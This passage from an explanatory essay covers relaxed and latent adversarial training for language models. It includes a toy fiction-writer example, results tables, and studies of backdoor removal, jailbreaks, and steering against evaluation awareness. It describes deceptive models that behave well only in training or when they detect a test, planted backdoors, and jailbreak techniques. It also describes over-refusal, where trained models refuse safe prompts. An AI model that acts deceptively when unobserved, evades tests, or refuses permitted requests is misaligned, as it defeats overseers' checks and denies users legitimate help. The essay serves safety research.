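The overseer is an "amplified" version of the target, meaning a person who answers questions with the target's help. The person needs a way to understand questions about events that may never occur, so Hubinger suggests asking for the fair price of a bet. For the primes, the bet pays $1 if an opening contains them and somebody gets hurt, and returns the stake if the primes never appear. A fair price of 99 cents means an estimated 99% chance that somebody gets hurt if the primes do appear.

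Suppose that pupils use the fiction writer on a school website and the overseer makes the following estimates.

| Pseudo-input | Chance that an opening fits it | Chance of an injury if it does | Product, per million openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody carries hot soup down dark stairs | 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Somebody stands on a broken ladder | 1 in 20,000 | 30% | 15 |
| The opening contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in a billion | 99% | 0.001 |

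Of these, the attacker should offer the soup, for a penalty of 0.00003, or 30 per million. It could raise the penalty to 45 per million by joining two descriptions, as in "hot soup on dark stairs or a broken ladder", if no opening contains both. If training then cuts the injury rate in soup stories to 0.1%, the soup penalty falls to 1 per million, which is less than the ladder penalty.

The new penalty also makes the circular description harmless. Given "an opening that leads to an injury", the chance of an injury is 100%, and the chance that an opening fits the description is the target's overall injury rate. The product of the two is therefore that overall rate, which is close to zero for a safe target, so developers no longer have to ban the description. But the description doesn't help the overseer, who now has to estimate the overall rate without any hint about which openings to examine.

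Hubinger gives two reasons to keep an attacker in the scheme, even though the overseer could estimate the overall rate directly. A specific description is easier for the overseer to check, and developers can train the attacker by rewarding it for descriptions on which the overseer expects failures.

The primes, which motivated the scheme, receive almost no penalty in the table. This may be right if the failure is a scalded arm, although a website that handled a billion openings would have about a 63% chance of at least one such injury. It would be reckless if the failure were much worse. Hubinger notes that an expected cost can replace the probability, so that worse failures count for more. If the primes set off something a million times worse than a scald, the last row would count as 990 and the attacker would offer the primes first.

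### What the overseer has to work out

The overseer can't run the target on an opening whose digits nobody knows, so it has to predict what the target would do in a situation it can only describe. This is harder than any judge's job in the earlier methods.

Hubinger argues that this might be feasible because a condition the target can't detect can't affect its behaviour, so the overseer can ignore it. For example, if nothing in the fiction writer responds to whether a story takes place on a Tuesday, the overseer needn't consider Tuesdays. That leaves only the conditions the target can recognise, and the overseer can use the target to help identify them.

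For the penalty to guarantee anything, four things have to be true:

1. When the overseer estimates that failures are rarer than some limit, they really are.
2. If a target fails more often than the limit, there is a pseudo-input that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The attacker can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find a safe target, again without too much difficulty, that the overseer can confirm is safe.

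Hubinger considers the most critical requirement to be that the target is safe in a way the overseer can recognise. An overseer should be unsure about a target it doesn't understand. Because it must be nearly certain that a target is safe before clearing it, an attacker needs only a plausible story about how the target might fail. A perfectly safe fiction-writing model whose weights nobody can interpret would therefore keep receiving a penalty, and the developer couldn't tell it from a dangerous one.

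This is why Hubinger emphasizes looking inside the model. Ideally the overseer would find out what the target has learned about the world, what most affects its decisions, what it would do in situations that nobody can construct, and what goal it pursues, if any. Developers could inspect the model after training, reward it during training for being easy to interpret, or design it to be interpretable from the start. Hubinger expects that some combination will be necessary, and that any meaningful guarantee will be very hard to get without a good view of the model's internals.

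A red-team assistant for relaxed adversarial training therefore needs access to the target's weights much more than an assistant that writes ordinary attacks does. It also needs better tools than those in AuditBench, because confirming that a target has no dangerous behaviour is much harder than identifying one in a target known to have one.

Hubinger also describes a recursion problem. The overseer relies on help from the target it oversees, so a deceptive target could mislead the overseer about itself. The suggested remedy is to use an earlier version of the target that developers still trust. Suppose a target would need at least 1,000 training steps before it could fool the version it started from. Developers could check it after 999 steps and, if they found a problem, search the earlier steps for the point where it appeared and retrain from just before then. If they halved the range each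 time, they would need only about ten checks, provided the problem persists once it appears.

### Objections to the scheme

The attacker has to think of the target's trigger in advance, while the target only has to detect it. Finding a solution is usually harder than checking one, as RSA-2048 illustrates, so the attacker might seem to have the harder task even after Christiano's relaxation.

The reply is that the attacker needs to find only the rule, not the primes. If the fiction-writing model checks every opening for the primes, its weights must contain that check, and good enough tools could reveal it. Christiano also argued that training makes a model competent only through computations it performs during training, so a skilful failure probably relies on parts of the model that are also active on ordinary inputs. An overseer might therefore notice the check while the target continues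 a harmless story about soup.

This reply assumes that the check is readable. There is no quick general method for telling whether two differently written programs do the same thing, and a model could carry out the check in a form that nobody recognises. The reply also assumes that the rule already exists. Hubinger discusses models that behave well only because of some gap in their reasoning or knowledge. For example, a model that writes fiction might aim for high ratings from readers without having worked out that they prefer bloodier stories. It contains no trigger for the attacker to find, but it may start hurting characters once it has more information or more time to think. The attacker would have to predict a conclusion that the model hasn't reached. This seems to be the most serious problem with the reply, because a better view of the model's current thinking wouldn't solve it.

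Another difficulty is that $P(\alpha)$, the probability that a situation arises after release, depends partly on the model that training produces, which in turn depends on the pseudo-inputs the attacker offers. Suppose the attacker offers soup stories because pupils often write them. Training makes the target handle them safely, the stories become boring, and pupils switch to writing about ladders. If the attacker had predicted this and offered ladder stories instead, pupils might have kept writing about soup. There may be no pseudo-input that is still the best choice once training on it has changed what happens after release.

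Developers could avoid the loop by asking instead what inputs the target would meet if training stopped and they released the current version today. The answer doesn't depend on the attacker's next choice, but the overseer must reason about a release that won't take place, and nobody knows whether that is easier or harder than predicting the real one. Developers could also count the rest of the training as part of the target's future use. The problem looks minor for a story website, but it would matter more for a system powerful enough to change the world it is released into.

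Researchers also disagreed about one of Hubinger's suggestions for making models interpretable, which was that developers might separate a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for searching through possible actions, and an objective that guides the search. An overseer could then read the objective and check whether it is safe. Critics doubted that capable models would divide up this way, because there are probably many other ways to think intelligently. They saw no harm in studying such a model to clarify ideas, but were wary of relying on it as a plan.

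Hubinger's post also describes a model with no objective, which would only make predictions and leave decisions to people. But accurate prediction may require search. For example, to predict a technology company's share price on the day of a product launch, a model might have to work out whether the engineers could have solved a particular technical problem by looking for a solution itself.

Relaxed adversarial training does not depend on this argument. The penalty requires the overseer to predict unacceptable behaviour, and separate parts are only one way to make that easier.

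### Its place in the 2020 survey of alignment proposals

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared ways to train advanced systems safely, and five of the 11 included relaxed adversarial training as a component. In each of the five, it is meant to achieve inner alignment, which means ensuring that a model actually pursues the objective its developers train it on. The model learns to reduce the probability of catastrophe as estimated by an overseer, usually a person with the model's help, and specific pseudo-inputs play little part in the descriptions.

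| Proposal | What the model learns from | How this might affect oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Copying the answers of a person who can consult it | Each answer has a fixed standard, which may make the model's aim easier to check |
| Approval-based amplification | Such a person's approval | The model may learn to mislead the person, or to provide more useful information |
| Recursive reward modelling | A reward based on such a person's feedback | Rewards for long-term results may rule out the simplest check |
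| Amplification with an added reinforcement learning goal | Copying, plus a reward when the person does well at a task | The model may learn to explain itself clearly, or to manipulate the person |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Copying, plus helping the person predict a separate model | The person may foresee the separate model's misbehaviour, but that model could still do harm during training |

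The "simplest check" in the table is for myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what a person would have written, and not by the answer's later effects. Such a model would have no reason to behave well now in order to misbehave after release. Hubinger hopes an overseer could verify myopia more easily than it could detect deception directly.

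The survey compares relaxed adversarial training with intermittent oversight, in which the overseer inspects the model occasionally but the model doesn't train on the verdicts. A model might become deceptive between two inspections and then conceal this from the overseer. Relaxed adversarial training applies its penalty throughout training, so it could steer the model away from deception before it develops. It may need much more of the overseer's time, but the model has a better chance of passing inspection because it trains to pass.

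That training may also teach the model to satisfy the overseer's test without having the property the test is meant to detect, and its internals may become harder to read as a result. This is a version of the problem in *Sleeper Agents*, where training removed the visible failures but left the backdoor. One reply is that the test has to work only until the point when the model would become deceptive, since before then the model isn't deliberately trying to beat it. If so, developers face ordinary overfitting, a hard but familiar problem. The survey treats the question as open and offers arguments for the method but no experiments.

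*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that if developers want to use interpretability tools to evaluate a finished model, it may be prudent not to give the judge the same tools during training. Otherwise, the model would be trained against the tools used in the final check. This precaution is sensible but awkward for Hubinger's scheme, in which the overseer needs the best available tools during training.

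The same paper suggests another way to relax the attacker's task, by letting it generate internal activations instead of text. This is the idea behind latent adversarial training. In 2018, Christiano had listed control over a model's internal computation among the ways to help the attacker, but he warned that an attacker with too much control could make any model fail.

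## How well does relaxed adversarial training work in practice?

Latent adversarial training is the main version of relaxed adversarial training that researchers have built. The attacker changes the target's activations while the target processes an ordinary input, instead of writing or describing an opening, and the developer trains the target to behave well despite the change. Researchers had used the method on image classifiers by 2018. In 2022, Adam Jermyn's post *Latent Adversarial Training* proposed it as a form of relaxed adversarial training, aimed at models that behave well only because they recognise they are in training.

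Jermyn calls the attacker the Surgeon. The fiction writer reacts to the prime factors of RSA-2048, but the Surgeon can trigger the failure without finding them if one of the model's activations records whether they are present. The Surgeon can switch that activation on while the model writes a story about soup, and the developer sees the failure.

### One attack and one repair on two numbers

The method splits the target at a chosen layer. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns the activations into probabilities for the answer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

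$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the target's weights, $y_i$ is a good answer to $x_i$, and the loss $L$ is low when the target is likely to give that answer. In the inner step, the attacker looks for the change $\delta_i$ that raises the loss most, without exceeding the size limit $\epsilon$. In the outer step, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss while the change is in place.

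Suppose the fiction writer has only two activations at the chosen layer, one for heat and one for hurry, and both equal 1 when Ana carries her soup. The later layers compute the score

$$s = 3 \times \text{heat} + 4 \times \text{hurry} - 11$$

and hurt her with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score is −4, so the probability is 1.8%. With a size limit of 0.5, one round works as follows:

1. The score rises fastest in the direction (3, 4), which has length 5. The attacker moves 0.5 in that direction, so $\delta = (0.3, 0.4)$.
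2. The activations become (1.3, 1.4) and the score rises to −1.5. Ana now gets hurt 18% of the time.
3. The developer takes one gradient step, with a step size of 1, that makes a safe sentence more likely at (1.3, 1.4). The three numbers in the score become about 2.76, 3.74 and −11.18.
4. With the same change in place, the probability of an injury is now 8.7%. Without it, the probability is 0.9%.

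A real target has thousands of activations for each token, and the score doesn't change linearly with them. The attacker therefore changes them in several small steps and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the limit.

The choice of layer matters because an attacker that can change the last layer can force the target to write any word. Jermyn would bar the Surgeon from the last few layers, let it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limit the size of each change.

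A commenter on the post pointed out that a strict limit creates a different problem. The activation that records the factors might have to become very large before it has any effect. A Surgeon that can make only small changes would then have to find many changes in earlier layers that together switch that activation on, which could be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large ones or many small ones.

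Researchers choose the layer and the limit mostly by trial and error. Casper and colleagues settled on layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and they say the limit is difficult to choose in a principled way. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) attacks the embeddings and three later layers, with a limit of 6.0 and 16 steps per attack.

The formula above describes the untargeted form, in which the attacker only tries to make the good answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form for several kinds of harm. Their attacker aims for a particular bad answer $\tilde{y}$:

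$$\min_{\delta} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same in the toy example, where Ana is either safe or hurt. A real target model can also fail to write the safe sentence by writing nonsense, and an untargeted attack may produce only that. A targeted attack is more likely to find the harm the developer cares about, but the developer has to supply examples of it.

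### How a changed activation differs from a description

A changed activation is a pseudo-input in that it stands for any text that would have produced it. In the toy example, the later layers receive only the two numbers, so before the repair, any opening that produces (1.3, 1.4) would lead to an injury 18% of the time. The developer can run the later layers on those numbers to see what the target does, without having to write such an opening or predict the target's behavior. Predicting that behavior is the hardest part of the overseer's job in Hubinger's proposal.

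But there may be no opening that produces the changed activations. Casper and colleagues note that real inputs can't produce every possible combination of activations. Their program keeps each changed activation within the range found in the current batch of examples, which excludes extreme values but not impossible combinations. Sheshadri and colleagues change activations at four layers at once, which makes a matching text even less likely, because the activations at one layer largely determine those at the next. Training the target against activations that no text can produce may not help, and may make it worse at ordinary stories.

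Hubinger's penalty also depends on how likely a situation is to arise. Latent adversarial training only limits the size of the change to the activations, and a small change isn't necessarily a likely one.

A developer can't judge the change either. They can see that it makes the fiction writer hurt Ana, but they can't tell whether it means "the factors are present", "the year is 2030" or nothing at all. They can train on it but learn little about what was wrong.

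### The first experiments with language models

Casper and colleagues tested whether the untargeted form removes faults the developer doesn't know about. They planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained the models further on clean data with attacks on the input, attacks on a hidden layer, or random changes to that layer. For the language models, the input attacks changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. None of the further training used the backdoors' triggers.

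The clearest gains were in an image classifier. Training with latent attacks improved its combination of ordinary accuracy and resistance to 18 new kinds of attack by 68% more than training with input attacks did. The improvement was also 68% larger for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% larger for backdoors triggered by a natural feature.

The second model was a text classifier trained on Redwood's injury data. Here the improvement from latent attacks was only about 1% larger, both on the passages Redwood's contractors had written to fool a classifier and on the planted backdoors.

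In the third model, Llama 2 7B, latent attacks removed backdoors better than embedding attacks with one training dataset and worse with another. With some settings, all three kinds of training strengthened the backdoors, even the one that used random changes. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this.

Sheshadri and colleagues got much stronger results with targeted attacks. They trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests while an attacker changed its embeddings and four of its hidden layers to make it comply. The table gives attack success rates and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

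| Test | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answers | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Relaxed adversarial training protected the model against text attacks even though it used no attack text. On Llama 2 7B, it produced a model that was more robust on average than one trained with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, and it needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand, including one that presented the request as a question about history.

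Preference training with latent attacks also removed backdoors from five models that gave harmful answers after a secret keyword. The training used a separate set of harmful text, without the keyword or any of the models' own harmful answers. A reward model scored the safety of the models' answers when the keyword was present. One model scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after the same training with latent attacks.

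The paper seems to go too far in suggesting that this solves the problem in *Sleeper Agents*, where safety training left a backdoor in place. The researchers did not test the *Sleeper Agents* models, and their attacker knew roughly what kind of behaviour to look for. If the fiction writer's hidden behaviour were to advertise a brand of soup, an attacker that aimed for injuries might never trigger it.

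The third experiment tested whether models could forget dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. Training the models repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in those trained without latent attacks, and 59.9% in those trained with them. Both groups had apparently kept most of the knowledge.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) changed only the embeddings. Most changed embeddings match no real token, so these are pseudo-inputs too. The main advantage is speed, because the attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of testing hundreds of token swaps. One training update took 3.2 seconds, compared with about 26 minutes for R2D2.

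PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr-7B trained in this way, compared with 40% against the R2D2 version. PAIR still often succeeded against two other models, and the test had only 40 requests. When the researchers repeated one version of the training without the attacks, the model became no more robust, which is good evidence that the attacks caused the improvement.

They also found that the R2D2 model had partly learned to refuse commands, because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands. It refused the request "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely, and a polite phrasing also got it to comply with a dangerous request it had refused. The researchers saw this pattern in their own models too, although those refused far fewer harmless requests.

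### Later tests and stronger attacks

*MixAT* (2025) tested these methods with a wider set of attacks and counted a request as a failure if any attack worked. It tested two latent-trained versions of each model, labeled A and B in the table. The table also gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Training | PAIR succeeded | At least one attack succeeded | Safe prompts answered |
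|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None of these methods | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Embedding attacks | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent attacks, A | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent attacks, B | 37.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | None of these methods | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | Latent attacks, A | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | Latent attacks, B | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
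| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

PAIR's success rate fell by roughly two thirds in both studies, so the original finding holds up reasonably well for version A of Llama 3. PAIR succeeded on 20.0% of requests against that version in this test, compared with the 3.3% that Sheshadri and colleagues reported, but it was also far more successful here against the original model. The remaining risk is higher than in the original study, since somebody who can try several attacks still succeeds on 40% of requests.

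The results for Zephyr are worse. One latent-trained version failed almost as often as the original model. The other failed less often but refused most of the safe prompts. Its MMLU score also fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing on a four-choice test.

*MixAT* presents its own method as a remedy. It rewrites the text of the harmful requests before changing their embeddings, so the attacker starts from situations that the original requests don't cover. This worked far better on Zephyr, though the trained model still refused about a quarter of the safe prompts.

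A year later, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) suggested why starting from words helps. Existing methods find the worst change near each training prompt, but the prompts cover too little of what people might write. Models trained this way can resist an elaborate attack and still comply when somebody translates the request or puts it in the past tense. For the fiction writer, small changes to the activations from a story about soup may never lead to anything like a story about a runaway sledge.

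The researchers used a language model that can work backwards from an answer to prompts that might produce it. This model wrote 1,000 prompts for each kind of harm, and the researchers kept the 16 that worked best on the target. They then trained the target on these prompts while an attacker changed the embeddings. They report considerably better robustness than with earlier methods. Prompts written this way for Llama 3 8B also transferred much better than GCG's to other models, including one with latent adversarial training.

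Other follow-ups looked at what the training does inside the model. Jermyn's commenters had worried that a target might learn to hide its workings from the Surgeon instead of becoming safe. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite for refusals in Llama 2 7B. After the training, two directions in the activations accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model.

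Latent adversarial training may have made refusals easier to remove. After the researchers deleted each model's main refusal direction, the latent-trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4%, and a model trained with embedding attacks 38.1%. The small difference between the first two figures may be due to chance. The attack also requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues never meant their method to stop an attacker who could edit activations. The result is still a warning for developers who plan to publish a model's weights.

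Over-refusal may also have an internal cause. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) plots the activations of Llama 3 8B before and after such training. Harmful and harmless requests moved further apart, but harmful requests became harder to separate from those that only sound harmful. The paper's method adds a calibration step after training to correct for this.

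Some recent papers try to make the training more efficient. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) avoids updating all the weights. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) argues that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. It trains on abstract character traits instead and reports similar robustness with a thousandth of the examples. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the attacker changes the activations to make the model agree with an undesirable statement about its personality, and the model learns to keep disagreeing.

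The studies by Casper, Sheshadri, Xhonneux and their colleagues used language models with at most 8 billion parameters, and *MixAT* used models with up to 32 billion. These results don't show whether the method works on the largest commercial models or whether any laboratory uses it to train them.

### Making a model act as if nobody is testing it

Some situations are hard to write convincingly because the target recognises them as tests. A developer could instead give the target an ordinary test prompt and steer its activations away from representing the prompt as a test. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 to make a test-aware model act as if it were deployed, but they used steering only for evaluation, not for training.

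*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds on their method with six open models. The researchers compare each model's activations in natural conversations and in evaluations to find a direction associated with being tested. Steering along this direction pushes the model towards treating the conversation as a test, and steering against it does the opposite. They can steer the model while it reads the prompt or each time it writes a token.

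This is closer to Hubinger's idea of a pseudo-input than the changes in latent adversarial training are, because the researchers chose the direction for its meaning. But their evaluation prompts are school maths problems and questions about honesty and truth, which differ from ordinary conversation in subject and style, so the direction may also capture those differences. A developer could check this by finding the direction with one kind of test and trying it on another, and by comparing its effect with that of a random change of the same size.

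The target might also notice the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models to detect steering, and the best recognised up to 95.5% of changes that involved new concepts, with no false alarms on unchanged activations. The models needed special training to do this, and that training also made them easier to steer.

Google DeepMind's warning about interpretability tools also applies to steering. If a developer trains the target on the failures that steering reveals, steering becomes less reliable as a final check.

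### What nobody in these experiments has built

Latent adversarial training keeps the overall shape of the 2019 proposal but replaces most of its parts.

| | Hubinger's proposal | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker offers | A description that many inputs could fit | A change to the target's activations |
| How likely the situation is | The overseer estimates it | Nobody estimates it, but a limit keeps the change small |
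| How the developer detects a failure | The overseer predicts it, with help from the target | The later layers run, and a formula compares the result with example answers |
| What counts as success | The overseer understands the target well enough to confirm that it is safe | The target resists the attacks that the developer tries |

None of these experiments includes an assistant that proposes pseudo-inputs in words or a trained overseer that scores them. The language model that works backwards from answers comes closest to such an assistant, but it writes complete prompts, so it can't describe a situation that nobody can write out in full.

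The overseer would be harder to build. Researchers need examples of correct predictions to train it, but the proposal is meant for situations where nobody can run the target to find out what it does. They could get around this by planting the triggers themselves. For example, they could multiply two large primes, keep the primes secret, and build fiction-writing models that hurt a character only when a story's opening contains both primes. They could also build models that check for the primes but write nothing harmful when they find them.

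The assistant would receive a model's weights and propose a description, such as "the opening contains the factors of this number". The overseer would estimate how likely an injury is given that description. The researchers could then write an opening that fits it and run the model to check the estimate. After training the overseer on some of the models, they could test it on others with different kinds of trigger. If its estimates were still accurate, the researchers could use them as the penalty in training, then insert the secret primes and check whether anybody still gets hurt.
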